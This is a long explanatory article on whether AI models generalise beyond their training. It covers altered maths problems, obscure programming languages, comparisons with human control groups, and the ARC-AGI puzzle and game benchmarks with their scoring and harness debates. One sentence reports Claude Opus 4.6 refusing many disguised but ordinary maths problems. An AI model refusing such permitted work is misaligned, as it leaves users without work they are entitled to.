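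The eight models also seem to fail for different reasons. The drop disappeared for Microsoft's phi-2 when it wrote a short program to do the calculation, which suggests weak arithmetic. For the very small gemma-2b, it disappeared when the prompt asked for a list of the known quantities first, which suggests trouble keeping track of them. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned from training data.

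These results don't rule out a real drop in the other twelve models, because a test with 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of a few points. The fact that 21 of the 25 models had erred in the same direction also hints at a wider effect. But all 25 answered the same questions, so anything peculiar to those questions, such as smaller numbers, would shift every model's score the same way. The retest did not cover closed models, newer models or questions with irrelevant details added. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that small open models, specifically versions of Llama and Qwen with 4 to 8 billion parameters, still score lower on the altered questions than on GSM8K, and that extra training on the logical relations in a problem raises their scores.

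### Alterations that leave the problem intact

One way to answer the objection about harder questions is to keep the problem the same and disguise only its text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 reversible changes to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, such as reversing the order of the words, writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, or interleaving it with a second problem. Each prompt explained how to undo the change, and a short program confirmed that the original could be recovered exactly.

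The strongest closed models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were largely unaffected. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the disguised problems, which lowers its score but doesn't show how well it does mathematics. The five open models did much worse, with average drops of up to 54% and complete failure on some of the changes.

Golikov and colleagues describe the difficulty as constant, which is true of the mathematics. But the solver also has to decode the text, and a response that ran past 32,000 tokens (word fragments) counted as wrong. They partly addressed this with a second experiment, in which models solved several ordinary problems in a row and only the last one counted. Every open model did worse on a problem that came after others, even though there was nothing to decode. Some of the drop on disguised problems may therefore come from the length of the work rather than the strangeness of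 the text.

Some recent models still showed large drops on other tests. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) rewrote logic questions in obscure but equivalent forms, and two computer science students checked the rewritten versions. Average scores fell by about 41% to 49%, and the models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025. Equivalent questions need not be equally difficult, though. In one item, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn stand for 2, 4, 6 and 8. Jupiter is the fifth planet from the Sun and Saturn the sixth, so a solver has to follow the code and ignore their real positions.

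### Obscure programming languages

Performance fell most in programming. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems that the best models solve perfectly in Python, then asked for solutions in five languages invented as jokes or puzzles. These include Brainfuck, which has eight single-symbol commands; Whitespace, whose programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks; and Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays. Few public examples of code in these languages exist, and companies have no commercial reason to train models on them.

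The models received each language's documentation. Some versions of the test added three solved examples or up to five rounds of feedback from running the code. No model exceeded 11.2% in any language, and solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to coding agents. An agent here is a model inside a harness, the software that lets it edit files, run code and keep its work from one problem to the next. Each agent could test programs on its own computer as often as it liked and had three attempts at the hidden tests. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, took part in both studies:

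| Language | Public GitHub projects | Best score without agent tools (%) | Score as a coding agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 100 |

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, and its gap between Python and four of the five languages has almost disappeared. Weaker agents still scored poorly. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%, although it scored within three points of Opus on a standard test of fixing bugs in real Python projects.

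In the logs, the strong agents wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code. On one early problem, Opus wrote a Brainfuck program by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program about 13 times as long, which passed. When Sharma and colleagues required the agents to write Brainfuck directly, Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Written advice to use generators hardly helped weaker agents, but a small library of working Python helpers raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 solved problems to 64.

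Whether this counts as adaptation depends on what the test is for. The agents failed, changed their approach and recovered, which fits the ordinary meaning of adaptability well, but they recovered by turning most of an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. This doesn't matter to a company that wants working code in its in-house language. For a researcher studying whether a model can reason in Brainfuck, the relevant scores are 27 and 29, which are still far above the scores without agent tools.

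The first study's low scores also combine the effects of two causes, since Sharma and Chopra say that its languages are both rare and hard by design. Rarity does not explain the order of the scores. Models scored zero in Whitespace and highest in Befunge-98, although Whitespace has more public projects. Without a group of human programmers equally new to these languages, nobody can say how much of the original gap was due to unfamiliarity.

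### Human control groups

People also find unfamiliar versions harder. Wu and colleagues accept that this may be so under time pressure, but they expect people to cope if they have enough time to think and revise. They did not test anyone. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, could make a direct comparison, because an earlier study had asked 50 computer science students to predict the output of short programs. Some programs had misleading variable names. Others had meaningless names and a rearranged structure that hid the order of the steps. The programs still did exactly the same thing. Le and colleagues gave the same material to seven small models, and these are the percentages of correct predictions for the students and the two best models:

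| | Original code | Misleading names | Meaningless names and hidden order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5 | 38.0 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 34.2 | 33.0 |

On the most heavily disguised code, the students' scores fell by 9 points and the models' by 8 and 12. A researcher who had tested only the models might have blamed their training data for a drop that people show too. Misleading names lowered the students' scores by about 2 points and the models' by 11 or 12. That difference is better evidence of a weakness particular to these models, which seem to rely more on the names than on the code. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than without, though they were a small group.

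Human comparisons can also support the opposite conclusion. In a linguistics olympiad puzzle, contestants work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) reports that contestants averaged 89% on a puzzle about Afrihili, a little-known language, while OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. Most of the puzzles o1 solved completely were about well-known languages such as Italian and Japanese. The contestants could manage the unfamiliar material, although they are not typical of people in general and o1 dates from 2024.

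*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) found that models do extremely well on standard school problems but often calculate answers to nonsensical ones without noticing that they make no sense. Schoolchildren make the same errors, and probably more of them, so a control group of schoolchildren would probably not outperform the models. If models make this mistake because they imitate familiar solution steps, children may make it for the same reason.

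### Models whose training data is known

Researchers can avoid guessing what a model was trained on by training one themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, taught models two operations on strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to perform two operations in a row and to write out the intermediate step.

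The models were right 100% of the time on combinations from their training. In one test, the training data included every pair of operations except the second operation performed twice. The models had seen that operation in both positions, yet they gave the correct final answer to the missing pair only 0.01% of the time. They learned it quickly when examples of the missing kind were added, at a rate of about 15 in every 100,000.

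Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem. With high probability, it holds that

test error ≤ training error + 2B·Δ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

where B is the largest possible error on one case and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. This is an upper limit. It allows the error to grow with the distance but does not require it to. When the test cases never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest error possible, so the theorem is compatible with any score, including a perfect one. The experiments have to carry the claim.

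These experiments show that a model can perform perfectly on its training distribution, write plausible steps and still fail on a simple recombination of familiar operations. They are weaker evidence about large commercial models, because a model that has seen only three pairs of operations has little to teach it that operations can be combined freely. CLIP, an image model, performed better on a style missing from its training data when the rest of that data covered many styles, and the variety of web text may help language models in a similar way.

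### When accuracy does not drop

An unchanged score is weak evidence of generalisation, because the altered questions may be familiar too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know how rare their changed rules are in training data. Apple published its templates in 2024, and anyone can use them to produce thousands of training questions about fruit picking with new names and numbers. The AIME problems have a similar weakness, because a model that decodes the zigzag text recovers the original competition problem. If it has memorised the solution, the test measures only its ability to decode the text.

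Here too, a low starting score limits how far accuracy can fall. In the comparison with students, Qwen3-0.6B scored 5.2% on the original code and 4.6% on the most heavily disguised code.

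## Grid puzzles with unseen rules: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

When a test rewords a question or changes its numbers, the model may still have trained on the original. François Chollet, then at Google, tried to avoid this problem with a collection of new puzzles, which he introduced in 2019. Each is a small puzzle made of coloured grids, with its own rule that the solver has to work out from a few examples. He called the collection the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and it is now known as ARC-AGI-1. A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

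### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that great skill proves little about a machine's intelligence, because its developers can produce that skill by supplying prior knowledge or data. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on knowledge programmed by people, and the project produced nothing of use beyond similar board games. OpenAI Five relied on data from practising the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years, and it beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people below champion level found reliable ways to win within days.

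Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table. It stores situations from a game, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough entries, it could play any game for which a developer can generate unlimited data, but its measure of similarity fixes how far it can generalise, however many entries it has. By contrast, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that also work on other problems.

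Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. Without some of its weights, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ S · G / (P + E) ]

Here S is the skill the system reaches on a task, and G is the generalisation difficulty, or how much of the solution the training examples leave out. P is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E is the relevant information it gained from practice. *ARCLE* (2024) notes that intelligence on this measure rises with generalisation difficulty and falls with prior knowledge and experience. A system that needs twice as much knowledge and practice as another to reach the same skill at the same difficulty scores half as much.

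Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because the formula measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, and no general method can find that length. Chollet offers the definition as a useful guide and accepts that others may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that a concept as sprawling as intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, though it accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence.

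The puzzles are a practical substitute for the formula. Every solver gets the same few examples and should need only the same basic knowledge, so P and E should be about equal for everyone. Differences in score should then reflect efficiency. This works only if no solver has had far more relevant practice than the others.

### New to the system or new to its developer

Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation by how much uncertainty a system can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalise, because it faces no uncertainty. A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs, after training on many similar ones, shows local generalisation. Chollet also calls this "robustness", although it includes new cases from an unchanged distribution. A domestic robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would show broad generalisation,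 which covers situations a system's makers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet attributed this ability only to people and possibly other intelligent species.

A situation can also be new to a system but familiar to its developer. In the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in human intelligence tests. In Chollet's view, the programmer solves the problem in such cases and the program records the solution. He therefore distinguishes "system-centric generalisation", the ability to handle situations new to the system, from "developer-aware generalisation", the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developer. Testing for the second requires tasks that developers have not seen, so ARC's official scores come from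 unpublished puzzles.

### How a puzzle works

The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire in early childhood. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that agents pursue goals, as well as small numbers and simple geometry. Each puzzle shows at least two pairs of input and output grids, usually about three, followed by an input grid without its output. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

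This example is adapted from a real puzzle that Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, discuss. Every grid is three cells by three, and each row of the input has one grey cell:

| | Position of the grey cell in rows 1, 2 and 3 of the input | Colour of rows 1, 2 and 3 of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | right, middle, left | green, yellow, red |
| Example 2 | middle, left, middle | yellow, red, yellow |
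| Test | left, right, right | ? |

In both examples, the position of the grey cell determines the row's colour, with left giving red, middle giving yellow and right giving green. The row number can't determine it, because the top row is green in the first example and yellow in the second. The answer is therefore a red row above two green ones. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if the grid has the right size and every cell is correct.

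Contest entries run offline, so the private puzzles should not leak. Testing a commercial model requires sending the puzzles to its maker's servers, so the organisers use a separate "semi-private" set for those models.

Two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers recruited more than 400 untrained people, showed each puzzle to between two and ten of them, and kept the puzzles that at least two had solved. The often-quoted statement that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is therefore true because of how the puzzles were selected. The figure is not an average score, since a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed could have been kept. Puzzles in the second set also take much longer, at about 300 seconds each compared with 30 for the first.

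### From 20% to 91%

| Date | System | Puzzles | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | about 20 |
| 2024 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5 |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 87.5 |
| 2025 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's software with Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 54 |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25 |

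The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Such methods dominated for three years, and the best score had risen only to about 30% by 2023. The 2024 winner used test-time training, a fairly literal form of adaptation in which a network already trained on other puzzles adjusts its weights to a new puzzle's examples before answering.

Weeks later, o3 scored 87.5%. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate of $346,000 for the computing, or about $3,500 for each of the 100 semi-private puzzles. Contest entrants worked under strict limits, so the two scores for 2024 are hardly comparable. Beger and colleagues cite reports that o3 had also trained on the public training puzzles. This broke no rule, because the organisers publish those puzzles to teach the format and the basic knowledge, but o3's score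 isn't adjusted for that practice. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough", but added that the test was "not an acid test for AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

ARC-AGI-2 puzzles need more steps of reasoning than ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and sometimes the solver has to interpret a symbol or apply several rules in sequence. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 contest winner scored 24.03% at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Commercial systems scored higher but cost more. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. Google's slower Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45% at $77 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq, a small AI company, scored 54% using Gemini 3 Pro at about $31 per puzzle. Its software runs the code written for each puzzle, checks it and fixes any errors, then combines several independent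 runs, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

A year later, contest entries running offline had passed them all. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's winning system scored 91.25% in the results released on 4 December 2026, and that three other teams scored above 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. In this entry, several copies of an open language model write and test programs for each puzzle in separate workspaces, and a further step inspects their work and revises the answers. The system ran for twelve hours on four graphics processors. Frieder credits the result to many complementary design and training choices, none of them decisive alone.

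### Private puzzles with familiar rules

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the contests, thinks that leading models have partly learned the test. ARC files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. As evidence, the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only the numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours.

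This is strong evidence that material about ARC was in the training data, but much weaker evidence about how the model solves puzzles. The public puzzles and their colour code are online, so a model trained on the web could easily know the code without having practised on the puzzles. The remark also does not suggest that the model had seen a private puzzle.

But a private puzzle can be familiar even if it has not leaked. Suppose there are 100 basic operations on grids, such as rotating, recolouring or filling a gap, and every rule applies three of them in order. That makes a million possible rules, and a developer who generates several million practice puzzles can cover nearly all of them. A system trained on those puzzles only needs to recognise the rule in a private puzzle, which it has probably seen before, even though the grid is new. Chollet's lookup table works the same way, except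 that it stores moves in a game.

The foundation describes a simple way to produce such practice. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles and solve them, keeps the solutions that pass an automatic check, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats. The foundation believes that leading models have gained dense coverage of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in this way, "either incidentally or intentionally". It has no direct evidence of how many generated puzzles any commercial model trained on. However, the 2025 contest winner openly relied on large amounts of generated data.

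Dense coverage makes developer-aware generalisation hard to test even when the puzzles stay secret, because developers who know the format can prepare for everything likely to appear in it. The foundation concludes that private puzzles must differ in kind from the published examples.

Coverage cannot explain every score. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 adjustable parameters, starts each puzzle from random weights, learns from that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, and solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Its designers did, however, use their knowledge of grids to structure the network. Large models also seem to need some work at test time. According to the foundation, the latest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 if they had to answer without a reasoning phase.

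Vakde argues in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the test is far from saturated as a measure of data efficiency, if one excludes large language models and systems that use many generated puzzles. His small model, trained from scratch in an hour and a half, scored 44% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. His argument fits Chollet's definition better than the headline scores do. The foundation's leaderboard plots each score against cost per puzzle as a measure of efficiency. That cost covers only the computing done during the test, but the E in Chollet's formula also includes all of a system's earlier training. Two systems with the same score and cost could differ a thousandfold in how much training they had beforehand.

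### Do the puzzles reward a narrow kind of search?

Pfister and Jud of Lab42, a research institute that ran two earlier ARC contests, object to the form of the puzzles. They point out that a small, fixed set of operations can express every rule, and that a solver can check a candidate rule against the examples before submitting an answer. A system can therefore succeed by trying enormous numbers of combinations, which they believe o3 did. Most problems outside the test don't permit this. Someone planning a journey has to decide what matters, such as money, time or comfort, before comparing routes. In an ARC puzzle that first step is already done, so the solver only has to compare the options.

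The history of the contests partly supports them. The 2020 winner did exactly what they describe, and Poetiq's and Frieder's systems both write programs and test them. But search without learning has never got very far. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a searcher that uses no neural network. It solves 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 each, which is impressive for the price but far below 91.25%. Search alone probably struggles because the number of possible rules grows so quickly with their length. With 100 operations, there are a million three-step rules and a trillion six-step rules, so on longer puzzles a system has to guess well which combinations to try. Pfister and Jud's account of o3 is also an inference, because OpenAI had not published how the model works.

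They also overstate how far the examples determine the rule, saying that a rule is correct exactly when it gives the right output for every example. But several rules can fit the same few examples. One program for generating extra versions of the grey-cell puzzle uses wider grids, divides each row into three regions and picks the colour by the region containing the odd cell. That rule fits the original examples, but a solver who had seen only three-by-three grids would have little reason to think of it. Choosing the rule the puzzle's author intended takes some judgement about which rules are natural.

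Chollet's own writings answer part of the criticism, although he was not addressing Pfister and Jud. In his 2019 paper, one example of an "intelligent system" is a program that reads an ARC puzzle and writes another program to solve it. Using search therefore does not disqualify a system for him, and he asks how much knowledge and practice the system needs to search well. He and his colleagues now largely agree with the critics about the value of checkable answers. In their January 2026 report, they say that AI reasoning systems can reliably automate a task if the training data covers the subject well and the task gives feedback that a machine can verify. They also judged that existing methods needed only more engineering to reach the 85% target on ARC-AGI-2, but that matching human efficiency would require new ideas. The 2026 contest confirmed the first half of that judgement within the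 year.

The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, answers the complaint about framing more directly, because it withholds the goal as well as the rules.

### Correct grids and intended rules

Filling in the right grid doesn't prove that a solver found the intended rule. In earlier work on similar puzzles, Beger, Mitchell and others had found that models sometimes relied on unintended shortcuts, and sometimes identified a plausible rule but failed to carry it out. For *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues gave five models the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and five further jobs on each puzzle:

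- write a Python program that applies the rule;
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

The three strongest models at the ordinary task, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, filled in 84% to 89% of the grids correctly. The five models completed every extra job on only 21% to 58% of puzzles, each scoring 25 to 52 percentage points lower than it did on the grids.

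Some of that drop occurs because a solver has to get all five jobs right. One that gets each job right 90% of the time, independently, gets all five right only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues examined this effect with 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had once completed every job. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five jobs once, and in 20.2% when given a single job five times. Most of those failures therefore look like inconsistency that a tester could find by repeating one kind of question, and varying the jobs adds about five percentage points.

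The ranking of the models is better evidence that one model can produce more correct grids than another but have a weaker command of the rule. Kimi K2.5 filled in the fewest grids correctly, 63.4% against 72.9% for MiniMax M2.5, but it completed all five jobs on 38.6% of the puzzles, nearly twice MiniMax's 20.6%.

Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but made a mistake in another job, the program agreed with the mistaken answer only 21% of the time. This figure is weaker evidence of contradiction than it seems, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. Each job also began in a fresh session, so the model may have found the rule in one session and missed it in the next.

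Since the public puzzles had probably been in the models' training data, Beger and colleagues wrote 50 new ones. On these, no model completed all five jobs more than 8% of the time, and the weakest did so 1% of the time. GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong answers that people had made or designed for the new puzzles, compared with 8% of human errors on the old ones. Contamination cannot explain all of the difference, because the new puzzles were probably also harder and some of their wrong answers were written to be deceptive. Two or three members of the team tried each new puzzle in its ordinary form, and the team kept it if at least one of them solved it. Nobody tested people on the five jobs, so there is no human baseline for the models' scores on them.

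## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles of earlier versions with small video games whose controls, rules and goal the player has to discover by playing. At release, the prompt for language models contained only an instruction to play a game and win, directions for sending a move, and a note that the model would see its own reply again on the next turn.

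### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A game offers some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels, which the player must complete in order. The first level is deliberately easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. A public game known only as tu93, for example, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to find out which shapes are the guards and what they do. The designers assume the same core knowledge as in the grid puzzles and avoid letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

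ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models on their makers' servers and keeps the other 55 for its contest. After its experience with the grid puzzles, it made the private games work differently from the public ones. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, the public games serve only as a demonstration.

The foundation also tried to check that the games differed from one another. For a pair of games, it asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This test catches near-copies but allows a good deal of overlap. For example, if each game takes 200 lines to solve alone, the separate solutions total 400 lines. A joint program of 200 lines would suggest that the games were too similar, because the second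 game would need no extra code. A joint program of 240 lines would not, even though the second game needed only 40 new lines.

The foundation also required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though it allowed more frequent wins on opening levels. In one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, without instructions and with one attempt each. A game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from how the games were selected, as it did for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists ten results for each public game. Nine of the ten players finished the game tu93, but only five finished wa30, and one player of vc33 completed no levels.

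### Scoring by actions

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many levels a system completes and how few actions it needs. The reasoning behind it is that a system which needs fewer actions has learned from less experience. Only moves that reach the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. If a_l is the number of actions the system takes on level l, and h_l is the human baseline, the level score is

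S_l = min(1.15, h_l / a_l)²

An unfinished level scores 0. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. The limit of 1.15 stops a single lucky shortcut from making up for poor play elsewhere. (The technical report gives the maximum level score as 115%, but its formula squares the limit, which makes the maximum 132%.)

For a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k, the score is

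E = min[ (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S_1 + 2·S_2 + … + n·S_n) / (1 + … + n) ]

Later levels count for more because they require a better understanding of the game. The left-hand fraction stops fast play on a few levels from compensating for levels the system never finished. The total score is the average of E over all games.

Here is an example with five levels:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
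|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.42 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 4.42/15, or 29.5%. This is below the limit for completing four levels, which is 10/15, or 66.7%.

Without squaring, the same play would score 42.7%. The foundation squares the ratio so that slow, blundering solutions score low. A system that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for the level. But the squared score is easy to misread. Someone who hears "29.5%" may think the system failed most levels, when it completed four out of five.

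The choice of human baseline also has a large effect on scores. At release, the baseline was the second-best player. ARC Prize later changed it to the median player and raised the limit on the ratio from 1.0 to 1.15, according to its release notes. If the second-best player needs 30% fewer actions than the median player, the same play scores about half as much against the second-best player's baseline, because the ratio is squared and 0.7² is 0.49.

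Even the median is demanding because it excludes everyone who gave up on the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A score of 100% therefore requires better than average human play, though a system would reach it by matching the typical successful player on every level of every game.

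To limit costs, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. This is true of the level itself, but a system stopped on level 2 also cannot play the later levels. If the system in the example had needed 120 actions on level 2 and played the rest as before, it would have scored 26.5% without the cut-off and 6.7% with it.

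### From below 1% to 100%

The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest with three hidden games scored 12.58%. Tufa Labs built a small network that learned which actions would change the picture, and used it to explore each game until the entry happened to win. Language models did far worse on the finished test, where the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% in March 2026. In a six-level game, completing only the first level at the baseline's pace is worth 1/21, or 4.8%. A model would score 0.50% by doing that in about six of 55 such games and completing no levels in the others.

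The table shows how official scores rose during 2026. The "standard" harness, which feeds a model its observations and stores its notes, is the same for every company's models. The "adapter" uses the model provider's own features for managing long conversations.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider's adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | |
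| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For the last three models, the higher scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and the standard-harness scores from Faisal. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points with the standard harness but trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 2 points when each model uses its provider's adapter.

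Many smaller models still fail almost completely on ARC-AGI-3, including some that do well on grid puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to find the goal for itself.

### Why the foundation refused harnesses

The foundation at first refused to use any specially built harness for official scores. It wanted to test a model under the same conditions as a person who arrives at the testing centre knowing nothing about the games. A harness might contain strategies from someone who had studied the games, and the score would then partly measure that person's intelligence. To show that a high score on the public games proves little, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves.

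It also had experimental evidence. Researchers built harnesses while they could see only three public games, and the foundation then ran them on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

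The foundation concluded that the success of hand-built harnesses on games their builders have seen does not carry over to unseen games. Its example doesn't fit that conclusion very well, because TR87 was not one of the three games it lists as visible to the researchers. If that list is complete, the Duke harness worked on one new game and failed on another. The TR87 result shows that the model could read the grids and send valid moves. The model's 0% score without the harness must have had another cause, most likely limits on what it could remember.

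### What the model was allowed to remember

In July, OpenAI argued that its models were forgetting their plans because of the foundation's software. The models are trained to reason privately before they reply, and the software discarded this reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

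The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most about 42 frames. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of vc33 alone.

OpenAI changed two general settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but the comparison is fair because the same model played the same games.

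It is less fair to compare that 38.3% with the official 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored, because official scores come from the semi-private games. It is also unclear which set is harder. The technical report describes the private games as significantly more difficult, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones.

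Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he says he would exclude harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but allow general settings that any customer can use, as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported. He conceded that this might make comparisons between companies less equal. The foundation now reports both kinds of score. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward any notes it writes, but not its private reasoning.

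The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider's adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. If "none" really means the model does no private reasoning, keeping that reasoning cannot explain the rise from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better access to the game's history probably explains it.

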